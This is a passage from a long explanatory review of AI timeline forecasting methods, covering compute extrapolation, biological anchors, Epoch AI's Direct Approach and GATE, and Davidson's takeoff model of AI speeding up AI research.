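For decades, forecasters such as Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg have used the growth of computing power to predict dates for advances in AI. For other technologies, a physical driver mostly hasn't predicted progress better than time alone. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts of cost from time alone with forecasts from cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, both missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

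A driver that grows at a steady rate carries the same information as the date. From 2019 to 2025, compute and the time horizon both grew steadily, so the record alone cannot show whether compute caused the time horizon to grow. Forecasts from compute and from the date differ only when the growth rate of compute changes. A forecaster who expects such a change needs a theory that links compute to the time horizon.

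Whitfill and colleagues supply one. Let Y be the time horizon, C the compute used for training, E the compute used for experiments, and A algorithmic efficiency. They assume that the horizon depends only on effective compute, A × C. If g stands for the growth rate of a quantity in log points a year, it follows that

g(Y) = γ × (g(C) + g(A))

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same.

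The next step is to explain g(A), the growth of algorithmic efficiency. Whitfill and colleagues borrow a standard economic model of how research produces ideas and assume that experiments are the only input. Algorithmic efficiency then grows at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. More experiments speed it up, and the more researchers have already found, the harder the next improvement becomes. If E grows steadily, A keeps rising until the top and the bottom of that fraction grow equally fast. At that point λ × g(E) equals β × g(A), so

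g(A) = (λ/β) × g(E)

Whitfill and colleagues calculate that algorithms adjust to this rate within months when compute is growing as fast as it has been. They also assume that training and experiments each take a fixed share of total research compute, R. All three then grow at the same rate, and the two equations combine into

g(Y) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g(R)

The horizon and total compute had both grown at constant rates, so γ must have been constant too. If γ stays constant, the horizon's growth rate remains proportional to that of compute. To forecast the horizon's growth rate, Whitfill and colleagues multiply the projected growth rate of compute by OpenAI's past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth.

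With γ estimated at about 0.45 and λ/β taken to be about 0.95, the whole multiplier is about 0.9. This fits reasonably well with OpenAI's record, in which the horizon and compute grew at almost the same rate, implying a multiplier close to 1. Solving the same equations for algorithmic progress gives an improvement of about 3.5-fold a year. That agrees with earlier estimates, though the interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

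#### The test on Llama and Qwen

The constancy of γ is the part of the theory that can be tested before compute growth slows. If γ is constant, log horizon plotted against log training compute should form a straight line within any family of models that share their algorithms, with the same slope in every family.

Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores and also ran METR's tasks on Llama, though less carefully than METR usually does. They fitted 30 data points with one common slope and a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The common slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after accounting for the separate levels (the shared-slope R²).

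The line levelled off at the top, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which was too little data for the largest model. Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same training loss, a measure of prediction error, and the R² rose to 0.949. A curve that bends downward fit better still, at 0.972, but it has an extra parameter, which can improve a fit to 30 points whether or not the bend is real.

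This is moderate support. The test can't show that γ will stay constant with more compute than these models used, and it doesn't check the assumption about research, since the algorithms within each family are fixed. Whitfill and colleagues note that other theories with a constant γ would pass the same test.

#### The forecast and what has changed since

The projected delay in one-month tasks, from 2029 to 2033, is based on OpenAI's spending plans to 2030. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that growth would then continue at its 2029–2030 rate and that FLOP per dollar would improve as fast as it did from 2018 to 2025.

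A slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones. If growth halves at the start of 2028, a milestone that the old trend would reach in early 2029 arrives a year late, since the remaining year of progress takes two. One due in early 2031 arrives three years late. This is why the delay is longer at 80% success than at 50%, and why a milestone that models reach before the slowdown isn't delayed.

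That last point matters now because one of the two observations behind the forecast no longer holds. The time horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, so it grows about tenfold a year, up from 3.3-fold in 2019–2025. At that rate, models would reach a time horizon of a month of work before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins.

Compute growth doesn't seem to have risen enough to explain the new doubling time. If compute were the only cause, the formula would require its growth to have risen from fourfold a year to about fifteenfold. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate from November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Cheaper chips make compute grow faster than spending, but not by enough to close the gap. Either γ has risen, or algorithms are improving faster than the growth of experiments can explain, or METR's newer tasks overstate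 the change.

The second possibility would contradict the model's most contested assumption, that compute, not labor, limits research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence against that assumption. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase.

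Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that this refutes the strongest versions of the bottleneck view, because extra labor roughly doubled the speed of progress before compute became a constraint. He still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later, or that some new algorithms may work only in larger training runs. The evidence is hard for outsiders to weigh because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

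In Whitfill and colleagues' version with staff, halving compute growth cuts the horizon's growth by 45%, so compute supplies about 90% of that growth, and a workforce that grows 1.6-fold a year supplies the other 10%. If AI made the effective workforce grow tenfold a year, labor's contribution would be almost five times as large. The horizon would then grow at about 94% of its old rate even with compute growth halved, and the delay from 2029 to 2033 would nearly disappear. This calculation assumes that labor can make up for missing compute without limit, which defenders of the bottleneck view deny.

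### Which trend to extend

All three cases assume that the chosen series leads to the milestone. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, argues that people who expect AI to automate all remote work within a few years have no such series. No benchmark measures the ability to do remote work. Labor's share of the US economy is relevant, but extending that trend gives a timeline of a century or longer. He thinks these people are really extrapolating from their sense of how impressive AI has become, and nobody knows how impressive a system must be before it can do most jobs.

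Erdil prefers revenue, specifically that of the chipmaker NVIDIA, which sells to most of the industry and reports its revenue every quarter. To set a threshold, he estimates that jobs people can do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States. He scales this up to the world, allowing for such jobs being less common elsewhere, and gets about $20 trillion. He supposes that AI could be doing all remote work when NVIDIA's annual revenue reaches that level.

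The date then depends on the curve.

- If revenue keeps growing at a constant percentage rate, it reaches $20 trillion in seven to eight years.
- If it keeps growing as it had since early 2023, by about $20 billion of annualized revenue each quarter, it takes around 250 years.
- Erdil's own forecast lies between them. The growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling, so if one doubling takes a year, the fifth takes about four.

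He expects a slowdown because fast-growing industries usually slow down. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s but, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since. His median estimate for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years, and he gave it a 30% chance of happening within ten.

Erdil reaches a similar date with another single-driver forecast. He expects AI systems to need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people they replace. If chips keep getting cheaper at the current rate, $10 trillion a year would buy about 10²⁶ FLOP per second in 20 years, around ten times his estimate for all human brains together. At the end of 2024, NVIDIA's data-center chips provided about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second.

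The revenue argument relies on a questionable assumption that AI will earn as much as the workers it replaces. If the price of a given ability falls 13-fold a year, AI could do the same work for far less. A revenue threshold ten times lower would take 3.3 fewer doublings to reach, which at the constant growth rate brings the date forward by more than three years. Erdil answers that harder tasks take more compute, so the savings on old abilities won't carry over to new ones. He points out that revenue per chip had stayed flat since ChatGPT's release, at roughly $10,000 a year per NVIDIA H100 equivalent, even though the models had improved dramatically. Zhu's finding that the price per completed task has stopped falling supports Erdil's argument.

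Erdil also expected no substantial acceleration in algorithmic progress until AI had automated much of the economy. If METR is right about Anthropic, the acceleration has come before that. It's still much smaller than the tenfold speed-up without much new compute that he gave a 10% chance, but it's a reason to put less weight on his prediction that the trends will slow.

His question about which trend to extend has held up better. Naam found a large gap between horizons extrapolated from benchmarks and those measured inside OpenAI and Google. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it sets for employees, including the two models with the highest scores on its capabilities index.

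## Forecasting from investment, hardware and algorithms together

Erdil objected that no trend leads all the way to the automation of remote work. A multi-input forecast avoids this problem by estimating how much effective compute the milestone requires, then finding the year in which developers can reach that amount.

### The product formula

To project effective compute, the forecaster multiplies separate growth rates:

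growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in FLOP per dollar × growth in training time × growth in algorithmic efficiency

Training time is a separate factor when "spending" means the purchase price of the chips, because a company that trains on the same chips for six months instead of three gets twice the FLOP. Forecasts that price FLOP over a chip's whole working life, as Epoch AI did in 2023, already include training time in spending, because a longer run uses more of the chip's life and so costs more.

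Astral Codex Ten's 2026 blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives rates drawn from Epoch AI's data. The first three factors together multiply training compute by 3.6 a year. Algorithmic efficiency contributes another factor of 3.0, for a combined factor of 10.7 before rounding, or about one order of magnitude a year.

### The biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used this method in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, released in 2020 in the post *Draft report on AI timelines*. She wanted to forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Nobody knew how much compute that would take, so she made six estimates, called biological anchors, using the human brain as a guide.

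Three of the six start from the brain's processing speed.

1. The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing does roughly the work of one FLOP. That makes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Cotra guesses that 2020 algorithms are ten times less efficient than the brain, so the AI needs 10¹⁶.
2. A neural network that runs at that speed would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.
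3. Scaling laws, which are curves fitted to past training runs, suggest that a network of that size needs about 10¹³ training examples.
4. If each example lasts H seconds from the model's point of view, training takes 10¹³ × 10¹⁶ × H, or 10²⁹ × H FLOP. Cotra's own distributions center on a figure ten times higher.

H is the effective horizon, the amount of experience the model needs before anyone can tell whether a change to it helped. Cotra considered values from one second to 32 years, and this was her largest source of uncertainty. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* explains why H is hard to estimate. An AI might learn to write essays from a million attempts at a whole essay, or from a million attempts at the next sentence, which would take far less compute. Nobody knew whether the hardest human tasks break into short pieces like this.

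The other three anchors are based on a human lifetime, evolution and the genome. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra calculated that a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs 10²⁴ FLOP over the 10⁹ seconds of growing up. She raised this to about 10²⁸, partly because evolved systems tend to be more efficient than engineered ones. For the evolution anchor, she multiplied the time since the first neurons (10¹⁶ seconds) by the number of animals alive at any moment (10²⁰) and by 10⁵ FLOP per second for each, treating the average animal as a nematode worm. The genome anchor keeps the brain's processing speed but assumes the AI needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10⁸.

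| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | higher | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's probabilities that each route is the cheapest one that works. The medians come from Epoch AI's guide to the report. The guide swaps the weights on the short and long horizons.

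Cotra then projected the inputs, each with a ceiling.

- **Algorithms:** The compute needed for a given result halves every two to three years, up to a total gain of one to five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor.
- **Hardware:** FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, up to a total gain of about two million-fold by 2100.
- **Spending:** The largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and the figure doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

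Cotra's model takes the probability of transformative AI by a given year to be the probability that developers could afford the required training computation by then. This gave about 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and nearly 80% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 and considered medians from 2040 to 2080 plausible.

These dates are estimates of when someone could afford the final training run. Transformative AI might come later, because developers also need suitable data and training environments. It might also come earlier, because an AI with uneven abilities could transform the economy without matching people at everything. Cotra expected the model to overstate the probabilities for the next few years and understate them for the distant future. Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, argued in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method is most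 useful for setting limits on the date.

### A simplified version

The largest training runs of 2020 used about 10²³ FLOP. If transformative AI takes 10³⁶ FLOP, a requirement between the medium- and long-horizon anchors, the gap is 13 orders of magnitude. Astral Codex Ten puts the total growth that Cotra expected at 3.6-fold a year, about a third of the 10.7-fold in Epoch AI's later data. At 3.6-fold a year, or 0.556 orders of magnitude, the gap closes in about 23 years, in 2043.

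In Cotra's projections, however, growth starts fast and then slows. Spending rises a thousandfold by 2025, from $1 million to $1 billion, while hardware and algorithms each improve about fourfold, which puts effective compute at 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. From then on, spending doubles every 2 years and hardware and algorithms each double every 2.5 years, so effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year. Around 2042 spending reaches 1% of US GDP and can then grow only as fast as the economy, which Cotra puts at 3% a year. Growth in effective compute falls to 1.8-fold a year, and it doesn't reach 10³⁶ FLOP until about 2050, seven years later than the simple estimate. The report's own curves also flatten before they reach their ceilings, which delays its dates further.

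### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's 2023 model projects the same inputs but replaces the anchors with a compute requirement calculated from a scaling law. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu developed the method and called it the Direct Approach.

The scaling law that Epoch AI uses, from DeepMind's work on a model called Chinchilla, gives a language model's loss, or error in predicting the next token:

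L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to past training runs, with α about 0.34 and β about 0.28. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data.

The smaller the gap between L and E, the less evidence each token provides that a text came from the model rather than a human expert. A judge then has to read more to tell the two apart. Epoch AI supposes that a model could do scientific work once the judge would need to read about as much text as a scientific paper contains.

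Epoch AI calculates that the average paper has 5,600 tokens. Its median guess is that a human judge needs 53 times as many tokens as a perfect judge to tell a model's text from a human's, so for a model's paper to pass as human-written, a perfect judge should still be unsure after about 105 tokens. If "unsure" means odds no better than 9 to 1, the log-odds can reach at most 2.2, which allows a gap between the model's text and human text of about 0.02 per token. By the scaling law's central values, the smallest training run that achieves this gap uses between 10³⁰ and 10³¹ FLOP.

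Epoch AI treats such results as a soft upper bound, because there may be ways to automate reasoning that take less compute than imitating expert text. It therefore moves each requirement two-sevenths of the way, in orders of magnitude, toward 10²⁵ FLOP, about the compute used in the largest training run at the time. A requirement of 10³² FLOP becomes 10³⁰, and the example above becomes roughly 10²⁹.

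The model then runs many simulations, each with randomly drawn values for the requirement, growth rates and limits. Transformative AI arrives by 2030 in 57% of the simulations and by 2050 in 85%, with a median of 2029 and a 90th percentile of 2084. Epoch AI warned that these dates are what extrapolation implies and aren't its overall view.

Much of the difference from Cotra's median of 2052 comes from the assumed compute requirement. The example's 10²⁹ FLOP is about 5.5 orders of magnitude below her medium-horizon anchor, a gap that would take about 14 years to close at the growth rate she projected for after 2025. The two approaches are otherwise almost the same, so a forecaster choosing between them is mostly choosing how to guess the compute the milestone requires.

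### Where data comes in

Neither product has a factor for data. Cotra counts training examples but assumes they cost almost nothing compared with computing. The Direct Approach includes dataset size, D, in its scaling law but sets no limit on how much text a developer can get. Other models usually treat data as part of algorithmic efficiency.

In the worked example, the training run that needs the least compute uses about 2 × 10¹⁶ tokens. Epoch AI took its figure for paper length from an analysis of 120 million scientific papers. At 5,600 tokens each, those papers would contain less than 10¹² tokens, so the run needs almost 30,000 times as much text. With a tenth of the run's tokens, the formula implies that no model of any size would reach the target, because the data term B / D^β alone is larger than the allowed gap. Synthetic data or better training methods may change the formula, but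 the forecast doesn't account for this.

A modeler can include data as a ceiling by estimating how many useful tokens will exist each year, then calculating how much training compute they can support. Compute beyond that level adds little. Data limits are harder to account for in a model that counts better data as algorithmic progress, because the forecaster extends the efficiency trend without asking who will produce the data or what it will cost. If good data runs short, the shortage will look like a slowdown in algorithmic progress, and the forecaster might expect more researchers to fix it.

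A reader of Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* pointed out that if training examples cost money, the mix of parameters and data that uses the least compute under the Chinchilla law isn't the cheapest. A developer then saves money by training a larger model on fewer examples, which raises the compute requirement. This matters most for long tasks. Karnofsky warned that giving an AI a huge number of tries at something like scientific research might be prohibitively difficult, however cheap computing becomes.

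### Yudkowsky and the next paradigm

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, rejected the method. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. Computers use energy so differently that he considered the comparison useless, and he thought comparing the computation used by brains and AI systems was no better justified.

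He also expected a new paradigm to make the calculation obsolete. The arrival date depends on available hardware, on what researchers know, and on how much hardware they need given what they know, and only available hardware is easy to graph. Methods can change a lot in three decades, and researchers look for the cheapest one, so they wouldn't use the expensive method that the forecaster had imagined. If transformative AI came much sooner through known methods, Cotra's date would still be wrong.

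Her defenders could reply that the model already has a term for better algorithms. By Yudkowsky's reckoning, that term implied that researchers using 2006 methods and about 50 times as much compute could have matched any AI result of 2021, which he thought plainly false.

Evidence from chess partly supports both sides. In Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the researcher Paul Christiano, who had advised Cotra, compares old and modern chess engines. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 computer championship using about 50 times less compute than the winner. Modern hardware would have cut the cost more than a thousandfold. Software progress therefore looks modest for a level of play that programs had already reached. It looks far more important for 2015-level play, which old programs can't reach at any practical scale. A constant halving time fits levels already reached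 much better, but Cotra's model applies it to a level of ability that no system had reached.

A new paradigm could also need more compute, as deep learning did compared with the methods that Moravec knew in 1988. Yudkowsky answered that knowledge mostly accumulates, so the most efficient known method tends to need less compute over time. That's a good reason to expect the requirement to fall, but he didn't estimate how fast. His argument supports wider error bars and a somewhat earlier date, but it doesn't give other forecasters a better number to use in their models.

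### Nostalgebraist and the parameter that matters

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's report rested mainly on the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. More broadly, he argued that a model can look complicated and still depend on one or two parameters, which may be among its weakest. He gave algorithmic progress as another example. Cotra had written that she spent less time on it than on any other main component. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, and she used her judgment to lengthen that to two to three years.

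In the simplified version above, restoring the 16-month halving time brings the date forward from 2050 to 2042. By then, algorithmic progress would have used up nearly all of Cotra's maximum of five orders of magnitude. Cutting the compute requirement tenfold moves the date by only four years. The halving time therefore deserved at least as much study as the anchors, which took up most of the report.

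A rough sensitivity test can miss the effects of individual inputs. Astral Codex Ten simultaneously changed the weights on the anchors, lowered the spending limit and economic growth, slowed the hardware trend, and sped up algorithmic progress. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. But faster algorithmic progress makes the date earlier, while slower hardware progress and lower spending make it later, so the small total change doesn't show that each input matters little. Changing one input at a time would have shown which ones matter.

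### Choices in building the model

Cotra used a probability distribution for the compute requirement but mostly single values for the other inputs. The distribution spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*. Marius Hobbhahn, who adapted her model in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, said that using single values made the forecast overconfident. In the version with constant growth, a rate of 3.6-fold a year leads to 2043. If growth is 1.5 times faster, the date is 2038, and if it's 1.5 times slower, the date is 2054. Because slower growth delays the date about twice as much as faster growth advances it, uncertainty about growth adds a long tail of late dates that a single value leaves out.

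The modeler also has to decide whether growth continues or slows. Constant growth is reasonable over a few years, but over decades the model needs ceilings. Epoch AI calculates actual spending as l × (1 − e^(−v/l)), where v is what spending would be without a limit and l is the limit. Growth slows gradually, and when v equals l, spending is 63% of the limit. The limits are guesses and mostly affect the late tail. Cotra called her hardware ceiling very unstable. Progress might also slow to a lower steady rate instead of stopping.

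The hardest choice is whether to link the inputs. Drawing each one separately is easy to check, but it assumes that a slowdown in one leaves the others alone. A reader of *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* gave a counterexample from chip factories, whose costs have grown exponentially along with chip performance. If both trends continued, building factories would take all of world GDP by about 2080. Holding factories to a stable share of the economy would mean slowing the growth in their costs about sixfold. If factory spending drove hardware progress, the doubling time for FLOP per dollar would then lengthen from 3.5 years to about 20.

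Links between inputs can also bring forecast dates forward, since better AI earns money that pays for more compute. Epoch AI notes that models that project inputs separately can exaggerate the chance of very long timelines. When one cause drives several inputs, their errors also tend to be correlated. If the growth rates of three inputs are each uncertain by 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, the total is uncertain by 0.17 when the errors are independent and by 0.3 when the inputs rise and fall together. Davidson's extension of Cotra's model adds another link, which turns it into a feedback model.

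## Adding AI's own contribution to AI research

In Cotra's model and the Direct Approach, the forecaster decides beforehand how fast algorithms will improve. A feedback model calculates that speed from each year's research, including the research done by AI systems. Four such models, published between 2023 and 2026, build on nearly the same equation.

### The research equation

With labor added as an input, the research equation that Whitfill and colleagues used becomes

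growth rate of A = θ × L^α × E^ζ / A^β

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, L is research labor, E is the compute used for experiments, and θ is a constant that makes the formula match today's rate of progress. The economist Charles Jones published the original version of the formula in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies.

- **α, the labor exponent**, is the percentage by which research output rises when labor rises by 1%. It's below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work and wait for the same computers. At 0.2, doubling the staff raises output by 15%.
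- **ζ, the compute exponent**, is the same percentage for experiment compute. At 0.7, doubling the compute raises output by 62%.
- **β, the difficulty exponent**, sets how fast new ideas get harder to find. At 0.65, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 36% unless labor or compute rises to make up for it.

Dividing the exponent on research input by β gives the number of doublings of efficiency that each doubling of input can sustain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an estimate of β = 3.1 for the whole US-style economy of 1930 to 2015, assuming that researchers don't get in each other's way, so a doubling of research sustains about a third of a doubling in technology. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's paper on one of the four models, uses 1.25 doublings for software and 5.2 for hardware. The software figure comes from fields such as computer chess and image recognition,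 so it may not hold for the largest language models.

### When progress feeds itself

Suppose a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes AI systems better researchers and so raises total research output by x%. The extra research raises the growth rate of efficiency by x%, but the growth rate also falls by β% because ideas have become harder to find. If x is larger than β, progress speeds up even with no new staff or chips. If x is smaller, progress slows unless people keep adding inputs.

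Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the first case self-sustaining acceleration. Automating all research isn't enough to produce it, because new ideas can still get harder to find faster than the automated researchers improve.

Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimated that, for AI to reach the threshold, a one-point gain on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them implied about 9% since coding agents appeared, though the figure has been rising. The doubling in speed that METR estimated at Anthropic doesn't show whether AI has crossed the threshold, because Anthropic's compute was also growing, and growing inputs can accelerate progress for years without the threshold being met.

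### Substitutes or bottlenecks

The equation is a Cobb–Douglas function, which multiplies labor and compute, so extra labor always helps, though less and less. A more general formula has a parameter σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input becomes a bottleneck, while if it is above 1, either input can largely replace the other.

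The table shows research output when labor grows and compute stays fixed, if the two start with equal weight.

| σ | Labor × 10 | Labor × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (bottleneck) | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3 times | 266 times |

The choice matters little if labor rises tenfold but a great deal if it rises a thousandfold, so it affects forecasts of what happens after AI automates research more than forecasts of when that will happen.

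Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, based on how much each company shifted from staff toward compute as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their main version gave σ = 2.58, which makes compute and labor good substitutes. A second version replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford, which get more expensive as the largest models grow. That version gave σ = −0.10, which is not statistically different from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without extra experiments.

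If compute is a bottleneck, explosive growth from software alone requires a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible. If labor can replace compute, the exponent on research effort only has to exceed β.

The data are too limited to show which of the two versions is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year. Under that assumption, research compute cancels out of the second version, so its estimate depends only on how headcount changed. The first version has better data but leaves out the growing compute needs of frontier experiments.

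### Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson presented a model that starts from Cotra's distribution for the compute needed to train human-level AI, which has a median of 10³⁶ FLOP using 2020 algorithms. He then estimated the length of takeoff, which he defines as the time AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to automate all of them.

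The effective FLOP gap is the ratio between the effective compute needed for 100% of tasks and for 20%. Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude, though he considers one to eight plausible. The evidence is indirect. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's, and he guesses that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which suggests five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and ability among humans and other animals suggest about two orders of magnitude.

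Each step of the simulation then works as follows.

1. The product formula gives the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. That amount determines the share of tasks that AI can do in software research, hardware research and the rest of the economy. People move to the remaining tasks.
3. The extra research raises algorithmic efficiency and FLOP per dollar, according to separate versions of the research equation.
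4. The extra economic output pays for more chips, and the next step begins with a larger training run.

Davidson also expects investors to "wake up" once AI can automate about 6% of tasks. After that, the share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a ceiling, and human effort in hardware research grows by 17% a year instead of 4%.

Automating a share x of research tasks multiplies research input by at least 1/(1 − x), because people can concentrate on the remaining tasks. Plentiful AI labor on the automated tasks can also partly make up for scarce human labor on the others. Under Davidson's best guess for how far it can, the upper limit is 1/(1 − x)³. Automating half of the tasks therefore multiplies research input by 2 to 8, and automating 90% by 10 to 1,000. Limited compute for experiments reduces these gains.

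In Davidson's best-guess scenario, crossing the gap takes about 12 years with human investment alone and about five once automation is included. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how Epoch AI, which coded the model, ran 10,000 simulations with different parameter values. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, and the 10th and 90th percentiles were 0.8 and 12.5 years. The median date for full automation was 2043, ten years earlier than in Cotra's model with the same training requirements. Davidson attributes about six of those ten years to help from AI systems that can't yet do everything.

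#### Objections to the model

One objection is that the code spaces the tasks below the 20% mark in proportion to the gap above it, so raising the compute requirement for the hardest tasks lowers it for the easiest ones. Suppose a forecaster raises the requirement for the hardest tasks from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP and leaves the 20% mark at 10³². The requirement for automating 5% of tasks then falls from about 4 × 10³⁰ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and rapid growth in investment starts about two and a half years sooner.

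Davidson replies that if tasks are bunched together above the 20% mark, they are probably more bunched below it too. That's a reasonable guess for a forecaster who knows nothing else, but a poor one for someone who thinks the last tasks require a different kind of training. The standard settings don't let that person change the bunching on one side of the mark without changing it on the other.

Another objection concerns Davidson's conclusion that, for a given difficulty of human-level AI, a slower takeoff means an earlier arrival. In the model, a wider gap between the first useful AI systems and human-level AI puts the first useful systems closer to today, so they start speeding up research sooner. In the real world, whatever makes takeoff slow may also make those systems less helpful to research. Widening the gap to seven orders of magnitude, making tasks harder to substitute, and removing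 the option of using extra run-time computing to make up for less training together produce a slower takeoff and a later arrival. Davidson's conclusion holds only if the causes of a slow takeoff are unrelated to the other parameters.

The model also has a fixed list of tasks, although automation tends to create new ones. Davidson suggests lowering the substitution parameter and counting any new tasks in the requirement for full automation. But the requirement would then depend on how long takeoff lasts, which the model is supposed to calculate.

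Davidson himself notes that his model leaves out data as an input and delays in deploying AI, among other limitations. After adjusting for these by eye, he kept a median of three years and widened the 10th–90th percentile range to 0.3–20 years.

### GATE: investment and the wider economy

Davidson assumes how fast investment grows, whereas the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE) calculates investment. In GATE, an imaginary planner divides the world's income each year among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research to maximize the value of people's consumption over time.

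The research equation in *GATE* has one input, money:

growth rate of efficiency = θ × I^λ / S^φ

I is research spending, S is the efficiency already reached, and φ has the same role as β. Software and hardware each have an equation of this form. The default λ is 0.14 in both, so doubling the budget speeds up progress by only 10%. Epoch AI got this value by multiplying 0.4, the labor exponent estimated for a chess program, by 0.35, a factor that converts growth in spending into growth in labor. Better hardware helps only when new chips are bought, while better software also improves the chips already in use.

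In GATE, AI affects AI research indirectly. Larger training runs let AI automate more tasks, and the remaining compute runs "digital workers" that do them. Output rises, and the planner spends part of the gain on research. To keep the model simple, Epoch AI doesn't count human and AI researchers separately. Users who expect human researchers to remain a bottleneck can lower λ.

Several frictions slow the loop. The cost of adding chips rises more than quadratically with the speed of expansion, partly because a new chip factory takes roughly two years to build. Chips lose about 30% of their value a year, and the planet's ability to shed heat limits the total. In the model, investment in compute still exceeds 10% of world output, about 50 times the 2025 level, and economic growth reaches 2 to 20 times the usual 3% a year.

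#### Too fast for some critics and too slow for others

The podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* singled out GATE's default scenario, in which the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. Epoch AI had already acknowledged that some of the model's predictions are unrealistic. Under its default settings, the model's planner immediately devotes 20% of world output to AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year. Epoch AI partly blames the assumption that AI can replace people in every task without robots or other equipment, and recommends treating the results as qualitative.

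GATE's results also depend on the planner's foresight. Real investors don't know how much compute full automation will take, so they commit money gradually. GATE has an optional setting in which the planner learns this along the way, which reduces early investment. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, still defended the broader result that AI could justify far more investment than it now receives, and called for moderate optimism. That result can hold even if the forecast for 2027 is implausible, but anyone using GATE to date a milestone should turn on the uncertainty setting first.

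Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made the opposite complaint in Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*. He argued that GATE in effect ignores the possibility of AI that is faster or better than any human researcher. GATE also doesn't separate compute for experiments from compute for training and running models. The scenario built from GATE's 95th-percentile values was much milder than his own median forecast, and he suspected that no change of settings would fix this.

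The GATE paper concedes part of Greenblatt's objection. Epoch AI left out AI's effect on technology in general, partly because including it often makes growth run away to infinity, which the planner's calculation can't handle. Users can raise λ as high as 1, but that only makes money more productive. It doesn't represent AI researchers whose skill improves with each generation, so the objection still applies to anyone asking what happens once AI automates research.

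Golub, an economist who also reviewed the model, thought its assumptions about adjustment costs and the cost of running models were controversial. He still considered it valuable because writing the formulas down gives people "a starting point to argue about".

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model represents a single leading AI company in detail and leaves out the wider economy and hardware research. The forecaster enters estimates of the company's future compute and human workforce. The model then calculates how AI changes the company's research, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides into three stages.

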